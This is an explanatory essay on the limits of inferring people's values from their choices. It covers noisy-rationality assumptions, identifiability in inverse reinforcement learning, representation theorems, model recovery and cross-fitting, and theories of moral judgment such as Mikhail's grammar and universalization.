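The chess case can be settled with a very weak assumption, that people usually pick what they prefer when the choice is easy and they understand it. A researcher can show the player two moves and explain that one wins at once and the other loses at once. A player who wants to win will usually choose the winning move. The reversed planner violates the assumption because it leads to choices the player doesn't prefer, even in the easiest cases.

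Ordinary behavior is often less clear. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice's cards are so strong that Bob can beat her only with two particular tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls, which she could do for either of two opposite reasons. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he does have them. Seeing what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards would help, but only if the researcher assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

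The weak assumption does not help with mistakes that people also make in easy cases. Most researchers who infer values from behavior therefore make a stronger assumption, called *noisy rationality*, that people tend to choose what they value more and that their mistakes are random. This assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. For example, an employee may never get around to leaving the default pension fund, though they would prefer another fund if they thought about it. A researcher who assumes random mistakes will infer that the employee values the default fund more, and ten more years of the same behavior will make the researcher more confident in that wrong conclusion.

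So the reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is partly right. With a modest assumption, a researcher can infer the direction of a strong preference from choices, but telling whether a persistent habit is a taste or a bias requires an assumption about that particular habit.

### Noisy choices and the scale of utility

Noisy rationality usually takes the form of the *logistic choice rule*. The probability that a respondent chooses x over y is

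P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[U(x) − U(y)]))

where U is the respondent's utility function and β is their *sensitivity*. At β = 0 the respondent chooses at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the option with more utility.

With a sensitivity (β) of 1 and a utility difference of 2, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. It is also 0.88 with a sensitivity of 2 and a difference of 1, because the rule uses only the product of the two. Someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly can make the same choices as someone who cares less but chooses carefully. Doubling every utility and halving β changes none of the probabilities, so no further questions of this kind would tell the two people apart. A sensitivity of −1 and a difference of −2 also give 0.88. This is the case of the chess player who wants to lose, which researchers exclude by assuming that β is positive.

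Choices do reveal the ratios of utility differences if β, the respondent's sensitivity to those differences, is the same for each question. If a respondent chooses A over B 88% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, β times the utility gap is 2 for the first question and 1 for the second. The gap between A and B is then twice the gap between B and C, for any positive β. But if the respondent was half as sensitive on the question about B and C, the two gaps are equal.

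Random mistakes make it possible to infer these ratios. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward function than perfect ones. A respondent who never makes mistakes chooses A over B and B over C every time, which reveals the order of the options but not the size of the gaps between them. If mistakes follow the logistic rule with a known β, their frequency reveals the size of each gap.

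Skalse and colleagues caution that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise, which is hard to check. If the noise is normally distributed instead, the same 88% and 73% imply that one gap is 1.91 times the other. The respondent should then choose A over C 96.4% of the time, compared with 95.3% under the logistic rule. A researcher would need well over a thousand answers to that one question to tell which rule is right.

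### Rewards that arrive over time

The ambiguity grows when each action also affects which choices come next. Inferring a reward function from behavior in such settings is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that many reward functions generally make the same behavior optimal. One of them gives every action the same reward, which makes any behavior optimal.

For someone who always acts optimally, these changes to a reward function leave the best actions unchanged:

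- **Rescaling.** Multiply every reward by the same positive number.
- **Potential shaping.** Pick any number Φ(s) for each situation s, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the *discount factor*, the fraction of its worth that a reward keeps when it comes one step later.
- **Redistribution.** When an action has several possible outcomes, move reward from one outcome to another so that the average stays the same.

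Skalse and colleagues proved that if a person chooses by a logistic rule with a known β, potential shaping and redistribution are the only changes to the reward function that leave the choice probabilities the same. If the person always acts optimally, any change to the reward function that keeps the same best actions leaves their choices the same.

As an example of potential shaping, consider a commuter who can stop at a café on the way home. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 at the café and 0 everywhere else. Arriving at the café adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the commuter's reward. Leaving one step later subtracts 10, which is worth 9 when discounted to the moment of arrival, so it cancels the gain. Staying subtracts 1 at every step, and if the commuter stays forever, these discounted losses also add up to 9. A commuter who loves reaching the café and hates leaving it therefore makes the same choices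 as one who doesn't care about the café.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, counted how much of a noisy chooser's reward function can't be determined from their choices. With 10 situations and 4 possible actions in each, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The four choice probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so behavior supplies only three independent numbers per situation, or 30 in all. That leaves 10 numbers undetermined, one for each situation, which correspond to how good it is overall to be in that situation. Behavior doesn't reveal them because a person may choose an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads.

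Observing the same values in different environments can separate what someone values from how they decide. Cao and colleagues proved that if two agents share a reward function but differ enough in their discount factors, or in what their actions lead to, then at most one reward function fits both, apart from an added constant. With a discount factor of 0.5, the commuter who loves the café gains 9 on arrival and loses only 5 by leaving a step later, so this commuter will make a detour to stop there and the indifferent one will not.

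Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that more environments can remove from ambiguity that only reflects the units of reward. They show that if a researcher can choose any environment, the number needed to remove the first kind grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations.

The theorem of Cao and colleagues assumes that the researcher knows how noisy the agents are. If the noise level is unknown, the trade-off between scale and noise returns. The theorem also assumes that both agents have the same values. A researcher can easily arrange this with two copies of a program, but it is hard to establish for two people. Extra environments also don't help identify an unknown planner because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, the reversed chess player makes the same moves as the ordinary one in every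 environment.

A reward function that fits one environment can also fail badly in another. If an action succeeds half the time, a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure averages 5, and so does the reverse, so both fit the same behavior. If the action later succeeds 90% of the time, the averages become 9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when the chances of an action's outcomes change, the old behavior may place no limit on that action's average reward.

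### What a representation theorem proves

Economists and philosophers often justify talk of utility by a *representation theorem*. The best-known one, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, concerns a person's preferences among gambles. If the preferences meet certain conditions, such as never favoring A over B, B over C, and C over A, there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. Related theorems start from preferences alone and derive both a utility function and the person's degrees of belief.

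These theorems prove that a suitable function exists, but not that the person has it in their head or uses it to choose. Someone who follows the relative-difference rule, for example, never computes the function that describes their choices.

The uniqueness also holds only for someone who combines beliefs and utilities in the standard way. The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that a different measure of belief with a different rule can describe the same preferences. The measure b = 9p + 1 replaces each probability p and runs from 1 to 10. The new rule scores an option by multiplying each outcome's utility by b and subtracting that utility once. Plan A, with its 90% chance of saving 100 people, scores 9.1 × 100 − 100 = 810. Plan B, with its 40% chance of saving 200, scores 4.6 × 200 − 200 = 720. The new scores are always nine times the usual ones, which here are 90 and 80, so the order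 of the options never changes. But b is not a probability, because its values for Plan A's success and failure add up to 11 instead of 1. We therefore can't tell from the preferences whether the person's beliefs are like p or like b.

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise notes that nothing in the theorems indicates that the constructed probabilities match the person's actual degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, criticize the assumption that the two match. In a related paper, *Rejecting Representationalism*, they argue that the theorems can neither characterize people's beliefs and utilities nor justify the rule that people should maximize expected utility.

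If having a utility function only means having preferences that the function describes, then anyone whose preferences meet the conditions has one. But a utility function in this sense only summarizes the preferences and can't explain where they come from. The same is true of utilities that researchers fit to a language model's answers.

### Several values within one person

Pairwise choices can also hide a value completely. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study people who help design a decision rule, such as one for allocating kidneys, by answering questions about single cases. They assume that one person can give separate weights to several priorities, such as saving the most people, protecting family and treating everyone equally. Some priorities concern the pattern of decisions rather than any single case.

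In a simplified version of their example, there are two goods, and each can go to Ana or to Ben. The respondent gives a weight of 0.9 to making sure that both people get something and 0.1 to favoring family, and Ana is family. A researcher asks who should get the first good. Equality favors giving it to Ana if the second good goes to Ben, and to Ben if the second good goes to Ana. The researcher doesn't specify where the second good goes, so for a respondent who treats the two possibilities evenly, equality favors neither person. Family then decides the answer, and the same happens when the researcher asks about the second good.

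A researcher who fits a standard model to these answers will conclude that only family matters and recommend giving both goods to Ana. By the respondent's own weights, that allocation scores 0.1, while one good each would score 0.95. More questions of this kind can't correct the error. The weight on equality makes the answers less consistent, because family counts for only a tenth as much. But a respondent who cared only about family and had a tenth of the sensitivity would give identical answers, so the researcher can't tell a smaller weight on family from noisier answers. Any weight on equality that is at least 0 and less than 1 fits the data.

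The cancellation depends on the respondent treating the possibilities evenly. Someone who assumed the second good would go to Ben would choose Ana for the first for the sake of equality. A concern for equality would then affect the answers, but a researcher might well mistake it for a liking for Ana.

Flanigan and Si identify a separate problem when priorities conflict. People may have no settled answer to whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or 1,000 strangers, but the usual format makes them give one. In simulations, respondents chose between candidates by weighting five features, and the learning program assumed that their choices followed the logistic rule. When undecided, the respondents flipped a coin, went by their most important decisive feature, or chose the candidate most like themselves.

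The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on them still lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the available utility on average, though the loss was 17% to 39% in the worst single case. When respondents decided by their most important feature, the program gave that feature too much weight in 38 of 40 runs. Someone who checked only the average quality of the decisions would have seen little sign of this.

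Letting simulated respondents say that they couldn't decide made the estimated weights much more accurate. In one setting, the total error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 when the program used such answers, and 0.16 when respondents always had to choose, even though their noise followed the logistic rule perfectly. Real people also seem to experience this indecision. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people talked through three choices about kidney patients, and 18 of them showed signs of it, such as going back and forth or discomfort with choosing. But the simulated respondents reported their indecision faithfully, apart from some random noise, while real people may also say that they can't decide because they want to avoid the effort of choosing.

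## Why does accuracy on new data not single out the right model?

With enough adjustable numbers, a model can match a respondent's past choices without having found any pattern in them. An extreme case is a lookup table that stores the respondent's answer to every pair of rescue plans they have seen, including mistakes. This is *overfitting*, which means matching the accidents of one set of data. To guard against it, researchers fit a model to some of the judgments and test it on the rest, the *held-out data*. The lookup table would score about 50% on this test because it can only guess about new pairs.

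Accuracy on held-out data doesn't rule out a model that has the wrong mechanism but makes similar predictions. If the product formula predicts 95% of the choices of someone who follows the safety-first rule, it will also predict about 95% of that person's held-out choices, as long as the pairs come from the same source. A million more such pairs would only make the estimate of its accuracy more precise. New data reveal overfitting because chance patterns in the original data don't recur, but the formula will still agree with the rule on most new pairs.

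A model's *flexibility* is the range of data patterns it can fit when its adjustable numbers change, and more flexibility makes mimicry easier. The plain product formula has nothing to adjust, and it wrongly predicts that the respondent will prefer a 50% chance of saving 500 people to a 90% chance of saving 100. The researcher could raise each chance of success to a power c before multiplying, and choose the c that fits best. With c = 3, the safer plan scores 0.9³ × 100 = 72.9 and the larger one 0.5³ × 500 = 62.5, so the formula now predicts the respondent's choice. It also matches the respondent's rule in ranking an 85% chance of saving 150 above a 90% chance of saving 100. The adjusted formula could do well on held-out pairs too, and the researcher might conclude that the respondent exaggerates the danger of failure, when the respondent only checks whether the chances differ by more than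 ten percentage points.

How hard a test new data provide depends on how much they differ from the old data. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), which concerns models that predict brain activity, distinguishes testing on new measurements under the same conditions from the harder test of new conditions. For the rescue plans, the easiest test is to repeat the same pairs, and a harder one is to use new pairs from the same ranges. Both tests may include few pairs on which the rule and the formula disagree, so the researcher may have to choose such pairs deliberately.

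Correlated features make the problem worse. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in science, reports training 22 models of three kinds on simulated data in which many inputs were noisy functions of a single variable. The models can predict ordinary cases almost equally well but give substantially different predictions when one input changes, or when the inputs fall outside the range of the training data. The same problem can arise in models of values. If the plans that save more people nearly always save more children, a model that counts people and a model that counts children will both do well on held-out pairs.

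### Why weighted sums fit so many judgments

The weighted sums that Hoffman and others fitted to clinical judgments have only one adjustable number for each cue, yet they can approximate many other procedures. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, gave the main reason. In most of the settings psychologists had studied, the relationships were *conditionally monotone*, meaning that a higher score on a cue moves the result in the same direction whatever the other cues are. For example, a graduate applicant with a higher test score looks more promising whatever their grades. A weighted sum also rises or falls steadily with each cue. Dawes and Len Rorer simulated various conditionally monotone nonlinear rules and found that weighted sums closely matched the rules' results.

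Suppose a judge rates applicants by the lower of two scores and ignores the higher one. If the scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, their sum correlates .87 with the judge's ratings, even though the judge never adds the scores. A sum that gives one score double weight still correlates .82, although the judge treats the two scores alike.

Crude weights do well because different weighted sums of the same variables tend to correlate highly. Dawes pointed out that X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate .80 even when X and Y are uncorrelated. If X and Y correlate .50, as two measures of ability might, the correlation between the sums rises to .93.

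Measurement error has a similar effect. Dawes and Mark Gold considered a rule that accepts a case only if it is above a cutoff on each of two cues. On a graph of the cues, the boundary between acceptance and rejection is a right-angled corner. If the researcher measures the cues with error, the boundary that best separates the two groups becomes a curve. With enough error, it approaches a straight line, which is the kind of boundary a weighted sum produces.

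Dawes had earlier taken the success of weighted sums as a sign that they captured something about the judge. Researchers had fitted equations to experts' predictions and found that the equations usually predicted the real outcomes better than the experts did. Dawes's explanation in 1971 was that the experts followed valid principles inconsistently, and that the equation extracted the principles and left out the effects of headaches and boredom. Dawes then had an assistant construct equations with random weights, fixing only whether each cue counted for or against. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the comparison in 1974, and Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), summarized it. The figures are average correlations with the true outcome, and the random column averages 10,000 equations for each row:

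| What the judges predicted | Judges | Equations fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later ratings by faculty | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

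The random equations contained no information about any particular judge except the direction of each cue, yet on the whole they predicted at least as well as the equations fitted to the judges. So a fitted equation's accuracy was no evidence that its weights had captured an expert's policy. Dawes concluded that linear models are very useful in practice but "lousy models of human judgment", because they fit the data too easily.

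That conclusion leaves open whether a particular judge actually weighs and adds. Fitted weights can still be meaningful, since most of the accounting students who returned recognized their own. But it took a separate test to show this, because the accuracy of the equations could not.

### Three questions about a good fit

Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), argued that a close fit leaves out three things that a reader needs to know before believing a theory more. Suppose a theory holds that people find a rescue plan more attractive the more people it would save, and lets the researcher adjust the shape of the increase. In an invented experiment, the plan would save 100, 200 or 400 people, and 60%, 70% and 80% of respondents choose it over a fixed alternative. The theory fits perfectly. Roberts and Pashler would ask:

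- What does the theory rule out? It rules out a decrease, but it would have fitted 10%, 50% and 99% just as well.
- How variable are the data? If each percentage comes from ten people, the margin of error is 25 to 30 points either way, and the true percentages might even fall. With 1,000 people for each, the margin is about three points, and a decrease is very unlikely.
- What other outcomes were plausible beforehand? Hardly anyone would expect a plan to lose support because it saved more people. The safety-first rule, the product formula and almost any other account predict an increase as well.

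So even with 1,000 people for each percentage, the result only weakly supports this theory over its rivals. Roberts and Pashler recommend working out what a theory predicts for every value of its adjustable numbers, then checking whether a plausible alternative result would have contradicted the theory. They also make a sweeping claim about the history of psychology, that no theory resting mainly on close fits seems to have produced clear progress, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

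Held-out data help with only one problem of flexible models, which is that they can fit noise. *Theory as data compression* (2026) shows another problem, using two formulas for how people value delayed rewards. One is hyperbolic, like the 1/(1 + kD) formula, and the other, called constant sensitivity, is more flexible. When the researchers generated data from the hyperbolic formula, constant sensitivity could imitate it closely. Cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the held-out part, picked the true formula only about 60% of the time. AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalize models for having more parameters, did no better.

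Minimum description length, a criterion that also accounts for how many patterns each formula can fit, picked the hyperbolic formula almost every time. The confusion was also one-way. When the constant sensitivity formula generated data in which impatience grew with delay, the hyperbolic formula could not fit the data, and all the methods usually identified the true source.

### Model recovery and cross-fitting

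Researchers can check for this kind of confusion before they interpret a real result. In a *model recovery* study, they simulate data from a known model to see whether their analysis picks that model out:

1. Choose the candidate models, and give one of them plausible values for its adjustable numbers.
2. Use it to simulate answers to the questions in the real study, with a realistic amount of data and noise.
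3. Fit every candidate to the simulated answers, and see which one predicts held-out answers best.
4. Repeat this many times, with each candidate in turn as the source of the data.

Suppose a researcher compares a weighted sum with a heuristic and simulates 100 datasets from each (the numbers are invented):

| Source of the data | Weighted sum wins | Heuristic wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 95 | 5 |
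| Heuristic | 70 | 30 |

The weighted sum then wins on the real data. This is weaker evidence for the weighted sum than the top row suggests. The weighted sum won on 95% of the simulated datasets it had generated, but the heuristic had generated 70 of the 165 datasets on which the weighted sum won. If the two models were equally likely beforehand, the heuristic still has a 70/165 = 42% chance of being true. If the researcher had thought the heuristic twice as likely as the weighted sum, the chance is 60%. A win for the heuristic would have been much better evidence, because the heuristic had generated 30 of the 35 datasets on which it won, or 86%.

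*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* suggests reporting two tables when model recovery is imperfect. The confusion matrix shows how often each model fits best on data simulated from each model, and the inversion matrix gives the probability that each model generated the data, given which model fit best.

Counting wins ignores how large each win was. Wagenmakers and three colleagues, in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap* (2004), proposed a *cross-fitting* method that uses the margin. Schultheis and Naidu (2014), in *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method*, set out the steps for two models, A and B:

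1. Simulate a dataset from A.
2. Fit both models to it, and record how much better A fits than B.
3. Repeat many times, to find the range of margins that appears when A is true.
4. Do the same with B as the source, still recording how much better A fits.
5. Find the margin on the real data, and choose the model that more often produces a margin of about that size.

Let A be the weighted sum and B the heuristic. Suppose the weighted sum wins by 6.6 points on average when it is true and by 2.1 points when the heuristic is true. If the margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 4 points, this gives the 95 and 70 wins in the table. Now suppose the weighted sum wins by 3 points on the real data. Someone who picks the better fit would choose the weighted sum, but cross-fitting favors the heuristic, because a margin of that size is about 1.5 times as likely when the heuristic is true.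 A win by 8 points would favor the weighted sum by a factor of about 2.8.

The answer depends on which parameter values the researcher uses in the simulations. Schultheis and Naidu compared two ways of choosing them, using three formulas for how memory fades. The simplest formula is a special case of the other two, so the others can always fit at least as well, even when the simplest one generated the data. Taking parameter values from fits to the observed data rarely did better than choosing the best-fitting model, and often did worse. Drawing them from ranges fixed in advance worked much better. One likely reason is that models tuned to the same observations produce similar simulated data.

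*Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* simulated data from 12 models of how people revise their beliefs and recovered nearly all of them, including the two that mattered most for its conclusions. But recovery tests only the models on the list. If participants had used a thirteenth procedure, the analysis would still have selected one of the twelve.

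Researchers can also pick the right model and still misestimate its parameters, the numbers adjusted to fit the data. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) tested models of how people learn what others value by simulating data with known parameters and then estimating them from that data. The estimates correlated .97 with the true parameters when the model had one parameter, but .44 when it had nine. A researcher who used the larger model to infer nine separate motives could be badly wrong about several of them, even though the model had the correct form.

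### Twenty vision networks

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a much larger recovery study with 20 neural networks trained on images. The human data were 4.5 million judgments of similarity, not of value. In each trial, a person saw three photographs of objects, drawn from a set of 1,854, and picked the odd one out.

They fitted each network to the human choices as follows:

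1. Show the network every photograph, and record the activations of its final representational layer as a list of p numbers.
2. Transform each list with a p × p table of adjustable weights. A layer of 1,000 units, for example, would need a million weights.
3. Measure the similarity of two photographs by multiplying their transformed lists entry by entry and adding up the products.
4. Convert the three similarities in each trial into probabilities, so that the photograph outside the most similar pair is the likeliest odd one out.
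5. Adjust the weights until the probabilities match people's choices as well as possible, with a penalty for changing the network's original representation too much.

The transformation made the networks much better at predicting people. Several came close to the limit set by how much people disagree with one another, and none was significantly better than all the others. A researcher could not have told from these results which network was most like the human mind, but might have hoped that more data would settle it.

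To test whether the most accurate model is the right one, Avitan and Golan treated each fitted network in turn as if it were the human population. They first adjusted its randomness to match that of real people, who agree with the majority of other people 67.8% of the time. This source network then generated one random answer for each trial in a new set. Avitan and Golan refitted all 20 networks, including the source, to these answers, starting from their original representations. They then tested the networks on photographs not used for fitting, and counted a success if the source predicted best. They ran 600 such simulations at each of 18 sample sizes.

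The analysis identified the source less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training trials, and less than 50% of the time with 100,000. Guessing would have been right 5% of the time. Even with 4.2 million trials, the success rate was below 80% and had leveled off.

A network could lose to another network on data it had generated itself. It generated the data after being reshaped by millions of human judgments, but in the simulation it had to recover that shape from its original representation, and another network might start closer to the target. This would explain why the networks that had changed most to match people were the hardest to identify. Networks whose reshaped representations varied along many dimensions were also harder to identify. Some errors were systematic. OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 repeatedly won on data from other networks, and four of the 20 networks ranked below second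 place, on average, on their own data.

Differences in the number of weights don't explain the failures, because recovery was no better when Avitan and Golan cut every network down to 500 features. They also added ten more networks and asked only whether the source had been trained with labels, without labels, or with images paired with text. Even then, the analysis was right just 73.7% of the time.

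Avitan and Golan could better identify which network had generated the data when they allowed fewer adjustable weights, or none, but the networks then predicted human choices less well. So a researcher who picks the method with the most accurate predictions will tend to pick one that distinguishes poorly between the networks.

An 80% success rate is far above chance, so a win on held-out data was evidence about the source. The exact figure applies only to this task and these networks, not to models of values. In a study of real people, the true mechanism probably isn't among the candidates, which makes the problem harder than in the simulations. Researchers who fit large tables of weights to moral judgments still have the same reason to run this check.

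### Comparing models across samples

Avitan and Golan's problem remained even with millions of trials. In *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, Genkin and Engel (2020) had earlier described a different problem, caused by noise in limited data. They simulated the electrical pulses of nerve cells from a known process, described by a curve whose valleys are the states toward which a cell's activity tends to settle. They then used a program to try to reconstruct the curve from the pulses, improving the estimate step by step.

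At some point the guess closely matched the true curve, but the program continued and added bumps and valleys that fitted noise in the data. These barely changed accuracy on held-out pulses, so a long series of quite different curves scored about equally well. The held-out data contained noise too, so the highest score went to a nearly correct curve in some samples and to one with spurious valleys in others. Someone who interpreted the highest-scoring curve could have reported states that the cell did not have.

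Genkin and Engel addressed this problem by fitting the model separately to different samples and comparing curves of equal complexity. Real features should appear in the curves from every sample, while features that fit noise should differ between them. They increased the complexity until the curves diverged, and kept the last curves that agreed. This method recovered the true curve on simulated data. On recordings from monkey visual cortex, it gave a curve with two valleys, which suggests that the cells were switching between two states rather than just fluctuating around one.

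The remedy works when the model can represent the true process and noise is the main obstacle. It would not detect a model that predicts choices well but describes the wrong process. If a researcher split the safety-first respondent's choices in half and fitted the formula with the power c to each half, the two estimates of c would be about the same, and both would wrongly suggest that the respondent exaggerates the danger of failure.

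## What does good fit support if the claim is only about what is computed?

A modeler can drop the mechanism claim and keep only the function claim, which belongs to Marr's computational level. The modeler then doesn't have to decide between multiplying and adding logarithms. The safety-first rule is still a rival because it computes a different function. If the respondent follows that rule, the function claim is false, even if nobody ever asks about a pair of plans for which the rule and the product formula give different answers.

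A computational-level claim therefore covers more than the judgments the modeler has observed. It specifies a function that also applies to untested cases, and it explains why that function suits the task. For the rescue plans, the reason given was that the function tends to save the most people.

Changing the task can test which of two reasons explains a respondent's choices when both fit the original choices perfectly. Suppose a team that fails can try again, for up to three attempts, each with the same chance of success as before. Plan A's chance of saving 100 people rises from 90% to 99.9%, and plan B's chance of saving 200 rises from 40% to 78.4%. On average, B would then save about 157 people and A about 100. A respondent who wants to save as many people as possible, and understands the change, should switch from A to B. One who multiplies the two printed numbers out of habit will stay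 with A.

### Mikhail's moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail proposed that people judge actions with a tacit grammar. English speakers can recognize an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks, and Mikhail thinks people condemn some actions in the same way.

The standard examples involve a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one case, a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person, and most people say this is permissible. In another, the bystander can stop it only by throwing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path, and most people say this is wrong. On Mikhail's account, someone who hears such a story does roughly the following:

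1. Work out the order of events and what causes what.
2. Identify the good and bad effects, and any battery, meaning harmful contact without consent.
3. Separate what the bystander intends, as an end or a means, from side effects that the bystander only foresees.
4. Apply the rules. Battery and homicide are forbidden, but the *principle of double effect* permits an otherwise acceptable action with a harmful side effect if the good outweighs the harm and there is no better option.

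Throwing the man is forbidden because it is battery used as a means to stop the trolley. On the side track, the man's death is a side effect.

Mikhail's method was to collect considered judgments and look for rules that would imply them. This is a kind of fitting, even without adjustable numbers, because the theorist knows the verdicts while choosing the rules, so new cases provide a better test. In one pair of cases, the side track loops back toward the five people, and diverting the trolley helps only if something on the loop stops it. In the first version, a heavy man stops it. In the second, a heavy object stops it, and a man is standing in front of the object. The bystander throws the same switch and one man dies in both versions, but hitting him is a means of saving the five only in the first. The grammar therefore predicts more approval for the second version. Marc Hauser, Mikhail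 and others found a difference in that direction, though it was much smaller than the difference between the side track and the footbridge.

Someone could reach the same verdicts in all four cases without any of Mikhail's steps, by asking whether the plan would still have saved the five if the victim had not been there, and judging the action wrong if it would not. This shortcut computes a slightly different function. If two heavy people stood on the loop and either could stop the trolley, the plan would not depend on either one, so the shortcut would permit it. Under Mikhail's rules, the bystander would still be using them as a means. A researcher could therefore use this case to test the shortcut against Mikhail's rules. But a respondent who builds the full description and one who asks only a few well-chosen questions could agree on every case.

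Whether this matters depends on whether the grammar is meant to describe only what people compute or also how they compute it. Marr counted Chomsky's theory of language, Mikhail's inspiration, as a computational-level theory. But Demont, in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, describes such a grammar as an attempt to identify the unconscious processes behind people's linguistic dispositions, which is a claim about mechanism. Linguists have had trouble supporting that stronger claim. The philosopher Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, notes that the operations in generative grammars are often hard to detect psychologically. The trolley judgments are good evidence that people's verdicts depend on the difference between means and side effects, but much weaker evidence that people go through Mikhail's steps.

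### "What if everyone felt free to do that?"

Many people think it is wrong not to vote, although one vote almost never changes a national election. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) propose that people sometimes judge an action by imagining what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, which they call *universalization*. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but becoming one isn't wrong by this reasoning, because everyone already feels free to and few people want to.

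In the main example, 20 vacationers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens. If more than seven do, the fish die out. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. When the other 19 had no interest in the hook, 76% of participants said John could use it. When the others all wanted it but had held back to protect the fish, only 44% said so. John's action had the same consequences in both versions, so a judge who considered only actual consequences would not distinguish them.

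Participants might instead have inferred a social norm against the hook from the others' restraint. To check this, Levine and colleagues kept the restraint the same and varied whether heavy use would harm the fish. With no danger to the fish, 93% of participants accepted John's action, compared with 51% when there was danger. A norm inferred from the others' behavior would not explain that gap.

Their formula for the probability that someone finds the action acceptable is

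P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ[U(0) − U(n)] + β))

Here n is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, and U(n) is how well things would go for everyone if they all did. The number τ sets how strongly U(n) affects the judgment, and β sets how lenient people are when their acting would make no difference. Suppose, using invented values, that losing the fish lowers U by 1, τ is 2 and β is −1. The probability is then 0.73 when the interested people are too few to do harm and 0.27 when there are enough of them to do so.

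To test the formula in more detail, Levine and colleagues asked each participant about six values of n. The lake could support four users of the hook and would collapse at seven for some participants, and 10 and 13 for others. The researchers excluded half of the 700 participants for failing control questions. Of the rest, 55% always accepted John's action, 18% always rejected it, and 27% gave answers that varied with n. The researchers fitted τ and β only to this last group, about 95 people.

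The model used the same τ and β for both lakes, and took U from the ratings of a separate group who said how much better or worse things would go at each level of use. Fitting τ and β could not move the drop in approval from one threshold to the other, so the drop's position was predicted rather than fitted, and the judgments matched it well. The analysis left out everyone whose answers stayed the same, so the result describes a minority, but this exclusion did not guarantee that the minority's answers would change near the threshold.

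The formula also fitted better with the ratings than with an idealized U that stays flat and then drops at the threshold. Its AIC was 609 with the ratings and 621 with the idealized U, and lower is better. Both versions have two fitted numbers, so this difference means that, at their best settings, the judgments are e⁶, or about 400, times as likely with the ratings. This is strong evidence about the shape of U, but it doesn't support universalization over other theories, because both versions assume universalization.

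Several algorithms could produce these judgments. A participant might picture the lake with and without the hooks and compare how everyone fares. Another might check whether more people want the hook than the lake can support, without evaluating either outcome. Approval would then drop sharply at the threshold, but uncertainty about where the threshold lies would smooth the drop, making it look much like the one predicted from the ratings. A third participant might imagine the vacationers negotiating.

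The experiments also only partly settle which function people compute. One of them ruled out a version in which people consider only how universalization would affect John. John now ran a tour boat and wanted to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if too many people used it, which would hurt the fishers but not John. Acceptance still fell from 71% when the others were not interested in the oil to 42% when they were. But Levine and colleagues leave open whether people ask which rule would be best for everyone or which rule everyone would agree to. These questions can have different answers, for example when a rule benefits most people a little and ruins one person.

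They suggest that the function suits its task because universalization lets one person quickly find rules that benefit everyone, as negotiation or cultural evolution might do more slowly. This is plausible, but it depends on what happens when people live by such rules, which we can't learn from judgments about John.

### The dispute over Bayesian models

Levine and colleagues could not adjust U to fit the moral judgments, because other people had rated the outcomes. Critics of Bayesian models of cognition complain that modelers often can make this kind of adjustment. A Bayesian model describes what a person should conclude from evidence, given a *prior* (how probable they thought each hypothesis was beforehand) and a *likelihood* (how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis). To predict a choice, the modeler adds a utility function.

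Suppose a respondent sees a rescue crew succeed in three of four drills and estimates its chance of success. In a standard model, the prior works like a memory of earlier drills, with a successes and b failures, and the best estimate is

(a + 3) / (a + b + 4)

If the respondent answers 50%, a prior of one success and three failures makes that the best estimate, since 4/8 = 0.5. If the answer is 90%, a prior of 15 successes and one failure does the same, since 18/20 = 0.9. Any answer between 0% and 100% is rational under some prior, so a modeler who chooses the prior after hearing the answer learns nothing about whether people reason this way.

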